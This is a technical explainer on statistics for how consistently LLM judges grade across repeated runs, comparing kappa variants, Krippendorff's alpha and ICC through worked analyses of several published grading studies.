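*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* gives intervals of this kind for its LLM judges, calculated by resampling whole conversations. Over five runs, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (interval 0.95 to 0.98) and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (interval 0.89 to 0.94). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference in consistency between the two judges is unlikely to be due to chance in which conversations they rated.

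If several submissions come from one student or respond to one question, they may be borderline for the same reason, and resampling them one by one will make the interval too narrow. It is then better to resample by student or by question, keeping each one's submissions together.

Resampling submissions also treats the runs as fixed. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) resamples questionnaire items, keeping each item's three ratings together, and says that its intervals "condition on the three annotators". Likewise, the interval from 0.67 to 0.89 describes how these four runs would agree on other submissions of the same kind, but doesn't cover what a fifth run might do.

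Leaving out one run at a time shows how much the mean depends on each run. In the example, this gives the four trios from before. Mean kappa is 0.708 without A, 0.766 without B or without C, and 0.883 without D. The much higher mean without D shows that D is the outlier. The jackknife, a standard formula, turns these four values into a standard error. It sums their squared deviations from their mean, multiplies by (m − 1)/m and takes the square root. The result is 0.110, the same as the figure calculated from the numbers of departures.

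### Averaging pairs or using one coefficient

Statisticians call the mean of all pairwise kappas Light's kappa, after Richard Light's 1971 article *Measures of Response Agreement for Qualitative Data*. Its main advantage is that it works with any weights and comes with a table of pairwise kappas, which makes an outlying run easy to find.

Fleiss' kappa, from the same year, produces one coefficient for all the runs. It averages exact agreement over the pairs, as Light's does, but calculates chance agreement from the pooled scores of all runs rather than from each pair's marginal distributions. In its original form it has no weights. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the scores, but it accounts for the size of disagreements and handles missing scores. For interval scales, it squares the distance between two scores, much as quadratic kappa does. For ordinal scales, it uses a distance that depends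 on how many of the scores given lie between the two.

For the four runs, the choice hardly matters. The mean unweighted kappa and Fleiss' kappa are both 0.662, while the mean quadratic kappa is 0.881 and interval alpha is 0.882. When some runs are harsher than others, pooling usually lowers a coefficient slightly because it treats some of that difference as disagreement within a run. Alpha's small-sample correction raises it slightly.

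The choice can matter much more when graders use the scale differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified human examiners graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. The three pairwise weighted kappas were 0.38, 0.29 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.47, while alpha for the same scores was 0.36.

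The paper doesn't name its weights, but quadratic weights reproduce the kappas from the published scores. The same scores also give linear kappas.

| Pair of examiners | Quadratic kappa | Linear kappa | Squared distance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners A and B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 12.6 |
| Examiners A and C | 0.29 | 0.25 | 12.4 |
| Examiners B and C | 0.75 | 0.54 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.37 | |

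Examiners B and C agree well with each other and A agrees with neither, although the mean of 0.47 alone would suggest moderate agreement among all three. A's average kappa is 0.34, compared with 0.57 for B and 0.52 for C. Leaving out A raises alpha to 0.76, while leaving out B lowers it to 0.22 and leaving out C lowers it to 0.33.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.47 and 0.36 to averaging over pairs, which they say dilutes the effect of one outlying rater. The chance distances in the last column of the table give a more exact reason. Examiner A's scores range from 0 to 9, while B and C gave nothing below 3, so chance would produce much larger disagreements in the pairs that include A. The mean weights the three kappas equally, but alpha in effect gives more weight to pairs with a larger chance distance, so the good agreement between B and C counts for only about 14%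 instead of a third. Weighting the kappas this way gives 0.39, which accounts for most of the gap. In the constructed example, every pair has nearly the same chance distance, so the coefficients agree closely.

Examiner A is the outlier but isn't necessarily wrong. Most of the disagreement comes from three answers that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2, and the others gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading rules don't cover such a case, and both readings are compatible with them. On the other 12 answers, the examiners' alpha was 0.73. Likewise, one run of an LLM grader may have a low kappa because the rubric has a gap that the other runs all happened to fill in the same way.

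The study's estimates are also imprecise, because it used only 15 answers. The bootstrap interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Three LLM judges that graded the same answers had an alpha of 0.77, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.91. These intervals overlap, but the researchers calculated the difference between the two alphas within each resample, which is a better test because it compares the panels on the same answers. The interval for that difference runs from 0.03 to 0.76, so it only just excludes zero. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap treated the 15 answers as independent. They came from four people and one LLM, with three answers from each, and the three disputed answers all belong to one question.

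The researchers also ran each of the three LLM judges three more times at temperature 0, with different seeds. Alpha across the repeats was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Alpha between the three judges varied from 0.76 to 0.82, depending on which repeat the researchers used. Run-to-run noise therefore had only a small effect on the comparison between judges, at least for these answers.

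In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had LLM judges from three companies score the reasons that AI trading agents gave for their decisions. They calculated quadratic kappa for each pair of judges and averaged the three values, which gave 0.717. They are more careful than most to explain that this average is a "summary convention", not a new chance-corrected coefficient for three raters. The three values behind it could be quite different from each other.

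Their study shows that reporting kappa only for the overall score can also lose information. The 0.717 is for the overall score, but mean kappa on the six separate criteria ranged from 0.94 for whether the agent's actions were coherent to 0.20 for whether it had respected its constraints. The researchers had decided before scoring to make no headline claim about any criterion below 0.40, which ruled out a claim about constraints despite the good overall figure.

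The judges in the same paper made 5,500 calls on 1,100 trading decisions, because Claude scored each decision three times and GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored it once each. Chang and colleagues treat each decision as one observation, which avoids making the sample look five times larger than it is. They average Claude's three scores before calculating kappa, so the kappas involving Claude describe a steadier score than a single run would give.

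### What a reported spread is a spread of

A "±" after a mean kappa can describe variation across run pairs, models, questions or resamples, and papers don't always specify which. *Performance and reliability of large language models* (Güler, Muir and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the written exam of the European Board of Hand Surgery. The models took the exam rather than grading it, but the calculation is the same. Each model judged 300 statements true or false in five separate runs, giving ten run pairs per model and 100 kappas in all. The paper reports a mean kappa of 0.821 with a standard deviation of 0.127.

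The figure of 0.127 is the standard deviation of the ten models' mean kappas, which range from 0.585 for Grok-4 to 0.979 for Mistral Medium 3.1. Readers can check this from the published table. It measures how much the models differ in consistency, so it can't be used to tell whether any one model had an unusual run. If each model had the same mean but identical kappas across all its run pairs, the standard deviation would still be 0.127.

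The exam results also show why kappa has to be calculated from the answers to individual items. Grok-4's accuracy averaged 81%, with a standard deviation across runs of only one percentage point, or about three statements out of 300. But a kappa of 0.585 implies that any two runs differed on about 38 statements, if kappa was calculated from whether each answer was right or wrong. Accuracy stayed steady because Grok gained about as many right answers from one run to another as it lost. Similarly, a grader can give a class nearly the same average in every run while individual students' scores change.

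Sometimes the reported numbers show what a spread refers to. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had the model DeepSeek answer 44 questions about one research paper in eight separate runs. It compared the runs using cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in wording and content, rather than kappa. The average over all 28 run pairs was 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.175. But the averages for individual pairs all lay between 0.631 and 0.700, so their standard deviation can't be above about 0.035. The 0.175 must therefore come mainly from differences between questions. Factual questions got similar answers every time, while questions that asked for a justification got more varied ones. None of the eight runs stood out, so the large spread here is no reason to suspect a bad run.

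It isn't always clear what a reported spread in kappa was calculated across. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a mean kappa of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04 for several LLM judges with three runs each. That standard deviation might be across judges, run pairs or both.

With only three pairs, it is simpler to report all three kappas, or at least the lowest and highest, than a mean and standard deviation, which make a weak pair much harder to see. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* does this for chatbots that answered questions about root canal treatment on three different days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weighted kappas ranged from 0.689 to 0.730, while those of a chatbot called MedGebra ranged from 0.240 to 0.739. The 95% interval for MedGebra's lowest kappa runs from −0.107 to 0.587, so the true agreement between the two days in that pair could be anywhere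 from nil to moderate.

### Published kappas for repeated runs of a judge

Linear weights do appear in published work on LLM judges, often for comparisons between different models. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares two LLM judges that rated the severity of errors on a nine-level scale. Over 60,568 responses, linear kappa was 0.285 and quadratic kappa was 0.374. With so many responses, the low values can't be due to sampling noise. But the sample is incomplete because the second judge often failed to return a score. For one of the models they rated, both judges scored only 95 of 4,000 responses. Failed gradings are also a problem in repeated runs. If each run misses different submissions, each pair's kappa is calculated on a different set, so the values are not strictly comparable across pairs.

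*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses linear kappa to compare different models' scores on a five-point scale, but an ICC to compare three runs of the same model. It uses ICC(3,k), which measures the reliability of the three runs' average, as the GPT-4 figures from Hackl and colleagues did. A mean pairwise kappa describes single runs, so the two can't be compared directly.

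Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, ran a test that more closely matches the constructed example. Four LLM judges each graded an AI assistant's answers to 30 chemistry questions three times, scoring each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, including completeness and relevance. For each judge, the researchers averaged weighted kappa over the three pairs of runs and reported Fleiss' kappa alongside the average.

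Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. Claude's figure covers only 28 questions, because a content filter blocked two. GPT-5 was much less consistent in grading whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope than on the other criteria.

The paper states that its weights treat 0 and 0.5 as closer than 0 and 1, which is true of both linear and quadratic weights. The choice would affect the results, because on a three-point scale a one-step disagreement gets half credit with linear weights and three-quarters credit with quadratic ones. To tune their judge to human scores, the researchers used a separate measure that gives half credit for a one-step disagreement. This matches linear weighting without the correction for chance, but it doesn't establish which weights they used for kappa.

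Weighted kappa is questionable for the scope criterion, whatever the weights. The criterion's labels are "below target", "on target" and "above target", and the two extremes are opposite faults rather than the worst and best scores. Granqvist and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss their human annotators.

Their human data also show how pooling criteria can raise an overall kappa. Fleiss' kappa among the five annotators was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three criteria, so the average of the four is at most 0.36. But the researchers pooled the scores on all four criteria into one list and got an overall kappa of 0.54. Pooling raises kappa because some criteria get higher scores than others, and raters get credit for agreeing on which ones. If an LLM judge's overall kappa comes from pooling, it may be higher than the judge's consistency on a typical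 criterion for the same reason.

Cost usually limits the number of runs in such studies. *iRULER* (2026), which describes a tool that scores essays against a rubric, had gpt-4.1 grade each essay five times at a low temperature and calls five runs a practical trade-off between capturing the remaining randomness and keeping token costs down. It treats the five runs as five raters and summarises their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal for individual criteria and interval for the total score. It then averages the five runs before comparing them with expert scores. Granqvist and colleagues similarly take a majority vote over their three runs before comparing each judge with people. In both cases, the score compared with human scores is steadier than the score a user would get from a single run.

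## Medical exam answers graded twice

*Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM graders with doctors on medical exams at Sorbonne University in Paris. The dataset has 902 student answers to 12 short questions about liver and digestive diseases. Six LLMs and three doctors each graded every answer twice, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The doctors, who all co-wrote the paper, were two specialists in these diseases and a radiologist. They waited at least three months before grading again, so that they would be less likely to remember their first scores.

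Each prompt contained a question, one to ten examples of correct answers, the scoring rubric, any guidelines given to the doctors, and a list of student answers with duplicates removed. The models therefore graded many answers to the same question at once. They ran at their default temperatures, which normally leave sampling on. The paper doesn't state how much time passed between a model's two runs.

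The table shows how well each grader's two sets of scores agreed. The mean absolute error is the average difference between the two scores for the same answer, in points. "GPT-4o3" is the researchers' name for what is probably OpenAI's o3.

| Grader | Quadratic kappa (95% interval) | Unweighted kappa | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o3 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
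| GPT-5 | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.36 (0.30–0.42) | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Evaluator 1 (specialist) | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Evaluator 2 (specialist) | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.009 |
| Evaluator 3 (radiologist) | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | 0.76 | 0.08 |

Claude's kappas are higher than those of two of the three doctors, although Sidali and colleagues conclude that no model surpassed the doctors in reproducibility. No model surpassed Evaluator 2, who changed only about a dozen scores. The paper gives no self-agreement figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models that agreed least with the doctors.

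### Reading the coefficients together

The researchers also report an ICC for every comparison. Because the ICC is nearly equivalent to quadratic kappa, the two match to two decimals each time. With 902 answers, they differ by less than 0.001. The ICC therefore adds no new evidence, but unweighted kappa and the mean absolute error do.

Evaluator 3, for example, has a higher quadratic kappa than Evaluator 1 but a lower unweighted kappa. The paper doesn't include the tables of first and second scores that would explain this, but they can be estimated. If we assume that a quarter of the scores were 0.5 and the rest were split evenly between 0 and 1, the mean absolute errors calculated from the doctors' kappas match all the published ones. On that assumption, Evaluator 1 changed about 10% of the scores, about two in five of them by a full point. Evaluator 3 changed about 16%, almost all by half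 a point.

The paper doesn't report linear kappa, which would be about 0.84 for both doctors. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, proves that linear kappa on a three-point scale always lies between the unweighted and quadratic values, so Claude's must be between 0.90 and 0.93, and GPT-5's between 0.79 and 0.85.

Mistral Pro is unusual because its quadratic kappa (0.36) is no higher than its unweighted kappa (0.38). On a three-point scale, quadratic kappa is lower only if two-step disagreements are more common, relative to chance, than one-step disagreements. Warrens found only one published table with that pattern. The 0.02 difference could easily be noise, but even equal values would mean that Mistral Pro's grade changes between runs were not mostly small.

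The mean absolute error supports this. If every change had been half a point, an error of 0.28 would mean 56% of the scores changed. But a kappa of 0.38 implies that at most about 41% changed, assuming both runs used the three scores in similar proportions. So at least about 15% of the answers must have gone from no credit to full credit or the reverse.

Mistral also agreed better with the doctors than with itself. Its quadratic kappas against the majority score from the doctors' first grading were 0.63 and 0.56 in its two runs. If two runs are related only through the doctors' scores, the correlation between them should be the product of their correlations with those scores. Treating the kappas as correlations gives 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35, almost exactly Mistral's self-agreement, so its errors in one run were largely unrelated to its errors in the other. This could have happened if Mistral lost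 its place in the list and gave some students their neighbours' scores, but the published figures can't confirm it. For Claude, the product is 0.79, well below its self-agreement of 0.93, so Claude repeated many of its disagreements with the doctors.

### When the second run gives a different answer

GPT-4o3's agreement with the doctors' majority was 0.82 in its first run (interval 0.79 to 0.86) and 0.89 in its second (0.87 to 0.91). Claude's was 0.88 and then 0.90. From the first run alone, the researchers would have found GPT-4o3 clearly behind Claude and not clearly ahead of GPT-5, which had 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81). From the second run alone, GPT-4o3 would have looked about as good as Claude.

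Unweighted kappa barely rose, from 0.78 to 0.79, so GPT-4o3 disagreed with the doctors about equally often in both runs. But full-point disagreements fell from about 4% of the answers to about 1%, under the same assumption about how often each score occurs.

Two runs aren't enough to tell which of these results is typical. GPT-4o3's self-agreement of 0.85 doesn't help, because it would be the same whichever run was unusual.

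The researchers calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping with 3,000 resamples, but the intervals did not indicate that the runs could differ this much. Resampling answers captures random variation that affects each answer separately, because that variation is already in the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that the variance of an average score is the sum of a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the responses. But if all of GPT-4o3's variation affected each answer separately, a gap of 0.07 between runs would be more than three standard errors. More likely, something shifted many scores together in one run, such as a different reading of the guidelines for one question. Resampling answers from a single run can't show how often that happens.

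The intervals may also be too narrow because the 902 answers belong to only 12 questions, with 16 to 208 answers each. Some questions were harder to grade than others. Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least with one another were also among the worst for GPT-4o3 and Claude.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula in which such grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average group size and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. Here n is about 75. If ρ were only 0.05 (an invented value), the variance would be 4.7 times as large and the intervals 2.2 times as wide. Claude's interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.97 and GPT-5's from about 0.80 to 0.90, so they would overlap. On three real tests with grouped questions, Miller found that standard errors accounting for the grouping were between 1.1 and 3.05 times the naive ones.

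Software such as *evalci* (2026) can resample whole questions instead, but 12 questions are too few for a reliable result. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, which tends to understate uncertainty with fewer groups. Adding questions would improve the estimate more than adding answers to the same 12.

### Many answers in one prompt

Grading a list of answers together saves money, but the other answers can affect each score, just as earlier reports in a chat affected the scores in Zhou and colleagues' study. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this effect on 2,000 short science answers. Models graded the answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct in random batches of 25, then graded the same answers again in newly shuffled batches.

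Five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters switched between 11% and 22% of the answers between "correct" and a lower grade. Rewording the instructions or renaming the labels on the answers changed at most 8%. All the models used greedy decoding, so sampling didn't cause the changes. One model marked an answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two batches and correct in a third.

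The researchers also edited the text partway through grading to find out what caused the effect. This test included a second task, rating harmful comments. Replacing the model's earlier scores with scores from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%. The influence of earlier scores could make a run drift, because if sampling changes an early score, that change can affect later scores in the same list.

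Larger models were less sensitive, but four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions between batches across the two tasks. Closed models can be affected too. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compares relevance scores for text passages graded one at a time and in batches. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way, but Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores in batches, except to passages near the start.

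Sidali and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of context or order. They don't mention reshuffling the lists between runs. If the lists were the same both times, Claude's 0.93 measures only how well it repeats its scores for a fixed list, and the figure might be lower with a new order. But drift within a list could have made the models less consistent than they would be with one answer per prompt.

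Shuffling the list before the second run would include the effect of order in the measured inconsistency. Grading each answer in its own prompt would remove that effect. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fresh session for each batch, which prevents earlier batches from affecting later ones, but answers within a batch can still affect each other. Xie and Alanwar recommend separate prompts for ambiguous answers. They point out that these needn't cost much more, because providers charge much less for instructions repeated across prompts if the instructions are long enough to store.

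### Comparing a model's repeat with a doctor's

The doctors needed a gap of months so that they wouldn't remember their scores. A model in a fresh session has no memory of its previous run, so an immediate repeat is a fair test of how much chance affects its scores. But three months also gives a doctor time to become stricter, learn something or forget how a difficult case was settled. These changes can affect the doctors' figures but not the models', so the comparison probably favours the models.

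Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, treats the two kinds of repeat as different kinds of reliability. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Three LLMs did the same task ten times almost at once. The expert's kappas for the labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.29, and the models' from 0.50 to 0.85. Shvets attributes part of this difference to timing and doesn't use the size of the difference to measure how much more reliable the models are.

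People aren't perfectly consistent over a shorter gap either. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025), two people regraded one programming question from 30 exam papers after a few days (the paper gives the gap as both three days and a week). Their first and second scores were less closely correlated than scores from repeated runs of the same model at temperature 0. However, the paper's discussion describes ChatGPT as more variable than experienced graders, so the study is weak evidence on whether people or models grade more consistently.

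A human grader may also change a score because their grading has improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a mean self-agreement of only 0.44 (Krippendorff's alpha) for people who labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. It notes that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in skill. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn between fresh sessions, so learning can't explain its changed scores.

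Evaluator 1's first scores agreed better with those of the two colleagues (0.91 and 0.92) than with the doctor's own second scores (0.85). Graders usually agree better with themselves than with each other, as *Reliability of the test of gross motor development*, a review of studies of a children's movement test, points out. Evaluator 1 may have changed standards between the two gradings or graded less carefully the second time. Comparing the second scores with the colleagues' second scores would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper compares the doctors with one another only on their first grading.

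Human consistency also varies from one group of graders to another. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters graded about 25 medical answers twice, and their weighted kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. The rater with the lowest kappa gave the same grade both times to 11 of 23 answers. GPT-5's 0.85 is far higher than any of those kappas, but at the Sorbonne it only equals the least consistent doctor by quadratic kappa. The Sorbonne doctors were also running the study and scored short answers on a three-point scale, so they may have been more consistent than a typical teacher grading many essays.

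Waiting three months between a model's runs would match the doctors' schedule, but the provider might change the model in the meantime. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that another model version became unavailable during the study. It recommends regrading a fixed set of essays on a schedule to detect such shifts. A delayed repeat would still show an exam board whether students who sit the exam in different terms face the same standard.

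## Clinical summaries graded five times and geometry exams graded four times

The ICC and quadratic kappa were nearly identical throughout the Sorbonne study, but an ICC and an unweighted kappa from the same runs can differ widely. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score case summaries by medical students. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had ICCs between 0.88 and 0.92, good to excellent on a common scale, but its Fleiss' kappas were between 0.32 and 0.52, fair to moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

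The students had worked through virtual patients online and summarized each case in a short statement. The models scored 122 of these statements, in English or German, on six criteria. Four criteria were scored 0, 1 or 2: the use of precise clinical terms such as "acute" or "radiating", the translation of details into medical concepts, the narrowing of the diagnosis, and overall quality. The other two, factual accuracy and whether the statement identified the patient, were scored 0 or 1.

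Each model received four prompts. The first contained the rubric and the case, and the second added three scored examples. The other two were the same prompts with the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the one with examples also gave written reasons for their scores. Each combination of model and prompt ran five times in a row at temperature 0, usually within an hour or two.

### One run or the average of five

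Much of the gap between the ICCs and the kappas arises because Stadler and colleagues calculated the ICC for the average of five runs, which raises it, as in Hackl and colleagues' study of GPT-4. Fleiss' kappa measures how well single runs agree.

The published ICC can be converted to a single run. An ICC of 0.88 means that 88% of the variance in the averaged scores comes from differences between summaries and 12% from noise. If the noise is independent from run to run, averaging five runs divides its variance by five. A single run therefore has 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 units of noise for the same 0.88 units of real difference, and its ICC is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.60) = 0.59. In general, an ICC of R for the average of five runs becomes

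R / (5 − 4R)

for one run. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to predict how much a longer test would improve reliability, solved in the opposite direction.

| Model and prompt | ICC, average of five runs | ICC, one run | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, rubric only | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B, step by step | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, examples | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
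| Mistral 7B, examples and step by step | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, rubric only | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, other three prompts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Mistral Large, rubric only | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large, step by step | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mistral Large, both prompts with examples | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rubric only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, other three prompts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

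For Mistral 7B, the published ICCs are 0.40 to 0.56 higher than the kappas. After conversion, a little under half of that gap remains (0.18 to 0.27). For Mistral Large with the rubric only, conversion shrinks the gap from 0.26 to 0.04.

The conversion is less precise near 1. An ICC reported as 0.99 could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, which converts to a range of 0.93 to 0.975. Claude's kappa of 0.99 is still slightly above that range. This could happen if Claude rarely changed a score but changed it by two points when it did, or if the paper truncated its figures instead of rounding them.

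The single-run figure applies when a student gets feedback from one run, which is the use Stadler and colleagues intend. The five-run figure would apply to a system that graded everything five times and reported the average.

Reporting the ICC for an average of several runs instead of a single run can raise a grader's reliability label by two levels, even though the model and its ratings are the same. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a single-run ICC of 0.417 for GPT-4o-mini, which rated 11,513 research papers from their abstracts three times at temperature 0.3. That ICC is poor on the scale the paper uses. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three runs would have an ICC of 0.68, which is moderate, and the average of five would have 0.78, which is good.

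Averaging also doesn't remove errors that every run shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to publish both ICCs, as *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) does for three models that scored 996 answers three times each. It also reports exact agreement and the average difference between runs.

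### The rest of the gap

The remaining difference probably comes from small disagreements. Fleiss' kappa counts these as heavily as large ones, while the ICC, like quadratic kappa, weights each disagreement by its squared distance.

A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a grader gives 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Two scores picked at random will differ two-thirds of the time, and their average squared distance will be 4/3. If the grader never changes a score by more than one point between runs, its disagreement rate equals its average squared distance. Kappa is 1 minus that number divided by 2/3, and the ICC is 1 minus the same number divided by 4/3, so the ICC falls short of 1 by half as much. A kappa of 0.32 would correspond to a single-run ICC of 0.66, and a kappa of 0.52 to one of 0.76.

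Mistral 7B's converted ICCs for those two kappas are 0.59 and 0.70. Both are a little lower than in the simple case, which would be expected if most of its changes were one point and a few were two. On the same assumptions, linear kappa for the prompt with the lowest agreement would be a little under 0.5, which is between the other two coefficients.

This is only a rough check. The two yes-or-no criteria can't contribute to the gap on their own, because every disagreement on them is the same size. The paper doesn't explain how it combined six criteria into one ICC and one kappa. If it pooled them into a single list, both coefficients may have risen, as they did when Granqvist and colleagues pooled their annotators' ratings. If it averaged six separate ICCs, the conversion is only approximate.

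Stadler and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa as their main measure because the step from 0 to 1 in their rubric may not equal the step from 1 to 2. That is a fair reason to distrust the ICC here, but a weighted kappa for each pair of runs would have been a reasonable compromise. They calculated weighted kappas only to compare the models with human experts.

### Could an offset from the human scale explain it?

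The paper instead attributes the gap to a "systematic scoring bias", in which a model scores consistently but anchors its scale differently from the experts. It recommends calibrating the scores to correct for this.

Such an offset can't lower agreement between runs, because both coefficients are calculated only from the model's own scores. If a model graded every summary one point lower than the experts in all five runs, the runs would still be identical, and both the ICC and kappa would be 1. Similarly, with the rubric alone, Claude gave the same scores in all five runs, but only 59% of them matched the experts'.

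An offset that changed from run to run would lower both kappa and the ICC. The one-way ICC that Stadler and colleagues used treats differences in severity between runs as noise. One-point shifts might lower the ICC less than kappa, but again because of squared distances. Comparing the runs' average scores would show whether some runs were harsher.

The paper also reports the pattern mainly in GPT-4o and Mistral Large when they had only the rubric. But Mistral 7B has a larger gap than either of those models with every prompt.

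Calibration might still bring a model's scores closer to the experts', but it wouldn't make the model more consistent, because adding the same correction to every run doesn't change the differences between runs.

### Prompts that changed consistency but not accuracy

The effect of the prompts is harder to explain. With the rubric alone, GPT-4o's kappa across runs was 0.59. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised it to 0.94, but the share of its scores that matched the experts' stayed at 58%. Mistral Large's kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.91, while its share of matching scores stayed at 76%.

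The phrase had little chance to help by making the models reason in writing before scoring, because the final prompts told them to output only the scores. Timing may have affected the results. The five runs for each prompt took place together in a separate window of an hour or two, so a prompt tested at a busy time could look less consistent than one tested at a quiet time. Alternating the prompts within each session would separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of timing.

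Server load at a commercial provider can't explain Mistral 7B's variation, because the researchers ran the model on a single graphics processor in their institution's computing cloud. Rounding alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because rounding altered only about 1% of token choices in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, and Mistral 7B changed a much larger share of its scores. The researchers excluded eight invalid results from the model, such as a 3 on a scale that ended at 2.

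### A spread across criteria

The study's standard deviations for agreement with the experts are easy to misread because each covers 30 values, one for every criterion in every run. The values are chance-corrected coefficients (Gwet's AC1 or AC2), calculated separately for each model and prompt. Claude with the rubric alone had a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

Claude's five runs were identical in that condition, so the 0.23 spread comes entirely from differences between criteria. Claude's agreement with the experts was 0.99 on whether a summary identified the patient, but 0.33 on precise clinical terms. According to a note under the table, its spreads mainly reflect such differences.

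The same problem affects the standard error of 0.04 and the 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.72. Both were calculated as if the 30 values were independent, but the five runs were identical, so they add no information beyond one value for each of the six criteria. Using six values instead gives a standard error of about 0.10, which still leaves out the uncertainty from having only 122 summaries.

### The geometry exam

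*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* also reports high and low figures for the same runs, but this time averaging isn't the cause. The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade 435 handwritten scripts four times each. The scripts, marked out of 40, came from a geometry test in the June 2026 entrance exam for civil engineering in French-speaking Belgium.

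For each question, the model looked at an image of the student's answer and decided, yes or no, whether the answer met each of several criteria. Ordinary software then computed the mark by adding up the points for the criteria met. An example from the trigonometry test has five criteria worth 0.5 to 2 points each, with a maximum of 8. A solution that overlooked a negative square root failed one of the 2-point criteria and got a 6. The geometry test had 28 criteria in all.

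The single-run ICC for the totals was 0.991, and two runs gave the same total in 67.5% of comparisons. Only 49.0% of the students got the same total in all four runs.

These results are compatible because the students' totals differed so much. The totals had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, or a variance of about 73. The difference between a student's totals in two runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Its variance, 1.30, includes the noise of both runs, so each run has a noise variance of about 0.65. This is 0.9% of 73, which gives the ICC of 0.991. If the students' totals had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same noise would produce an ICC of about 0.84.

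The paper doesn't report kappa for the totals, but its other figures allow an estimate. The average difference between two runs was 0.578 points. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, two random totals would differ by about 9.6 points on average, so linear kappa is about 1 − 0.578 / 9.6 = 0.94. Quadratic kappa would be about 0.99, like the ICC. Unweighted kappa would be about 0.66, close to the exact agreement rate, because two random totals on such a long scale rarely match.

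| Measure, geometry totals | Value |
|---|---|
| Same total in all four runs | 49.0% |
| Same total in two runs | 67.5% |
| Unweighted kappa (estimated) | 0.66 |
| Linear kappa (estimated) | 0.94 |
| ICC, one run | 0.991 |
| ICC, average of four runs | 0.998 |

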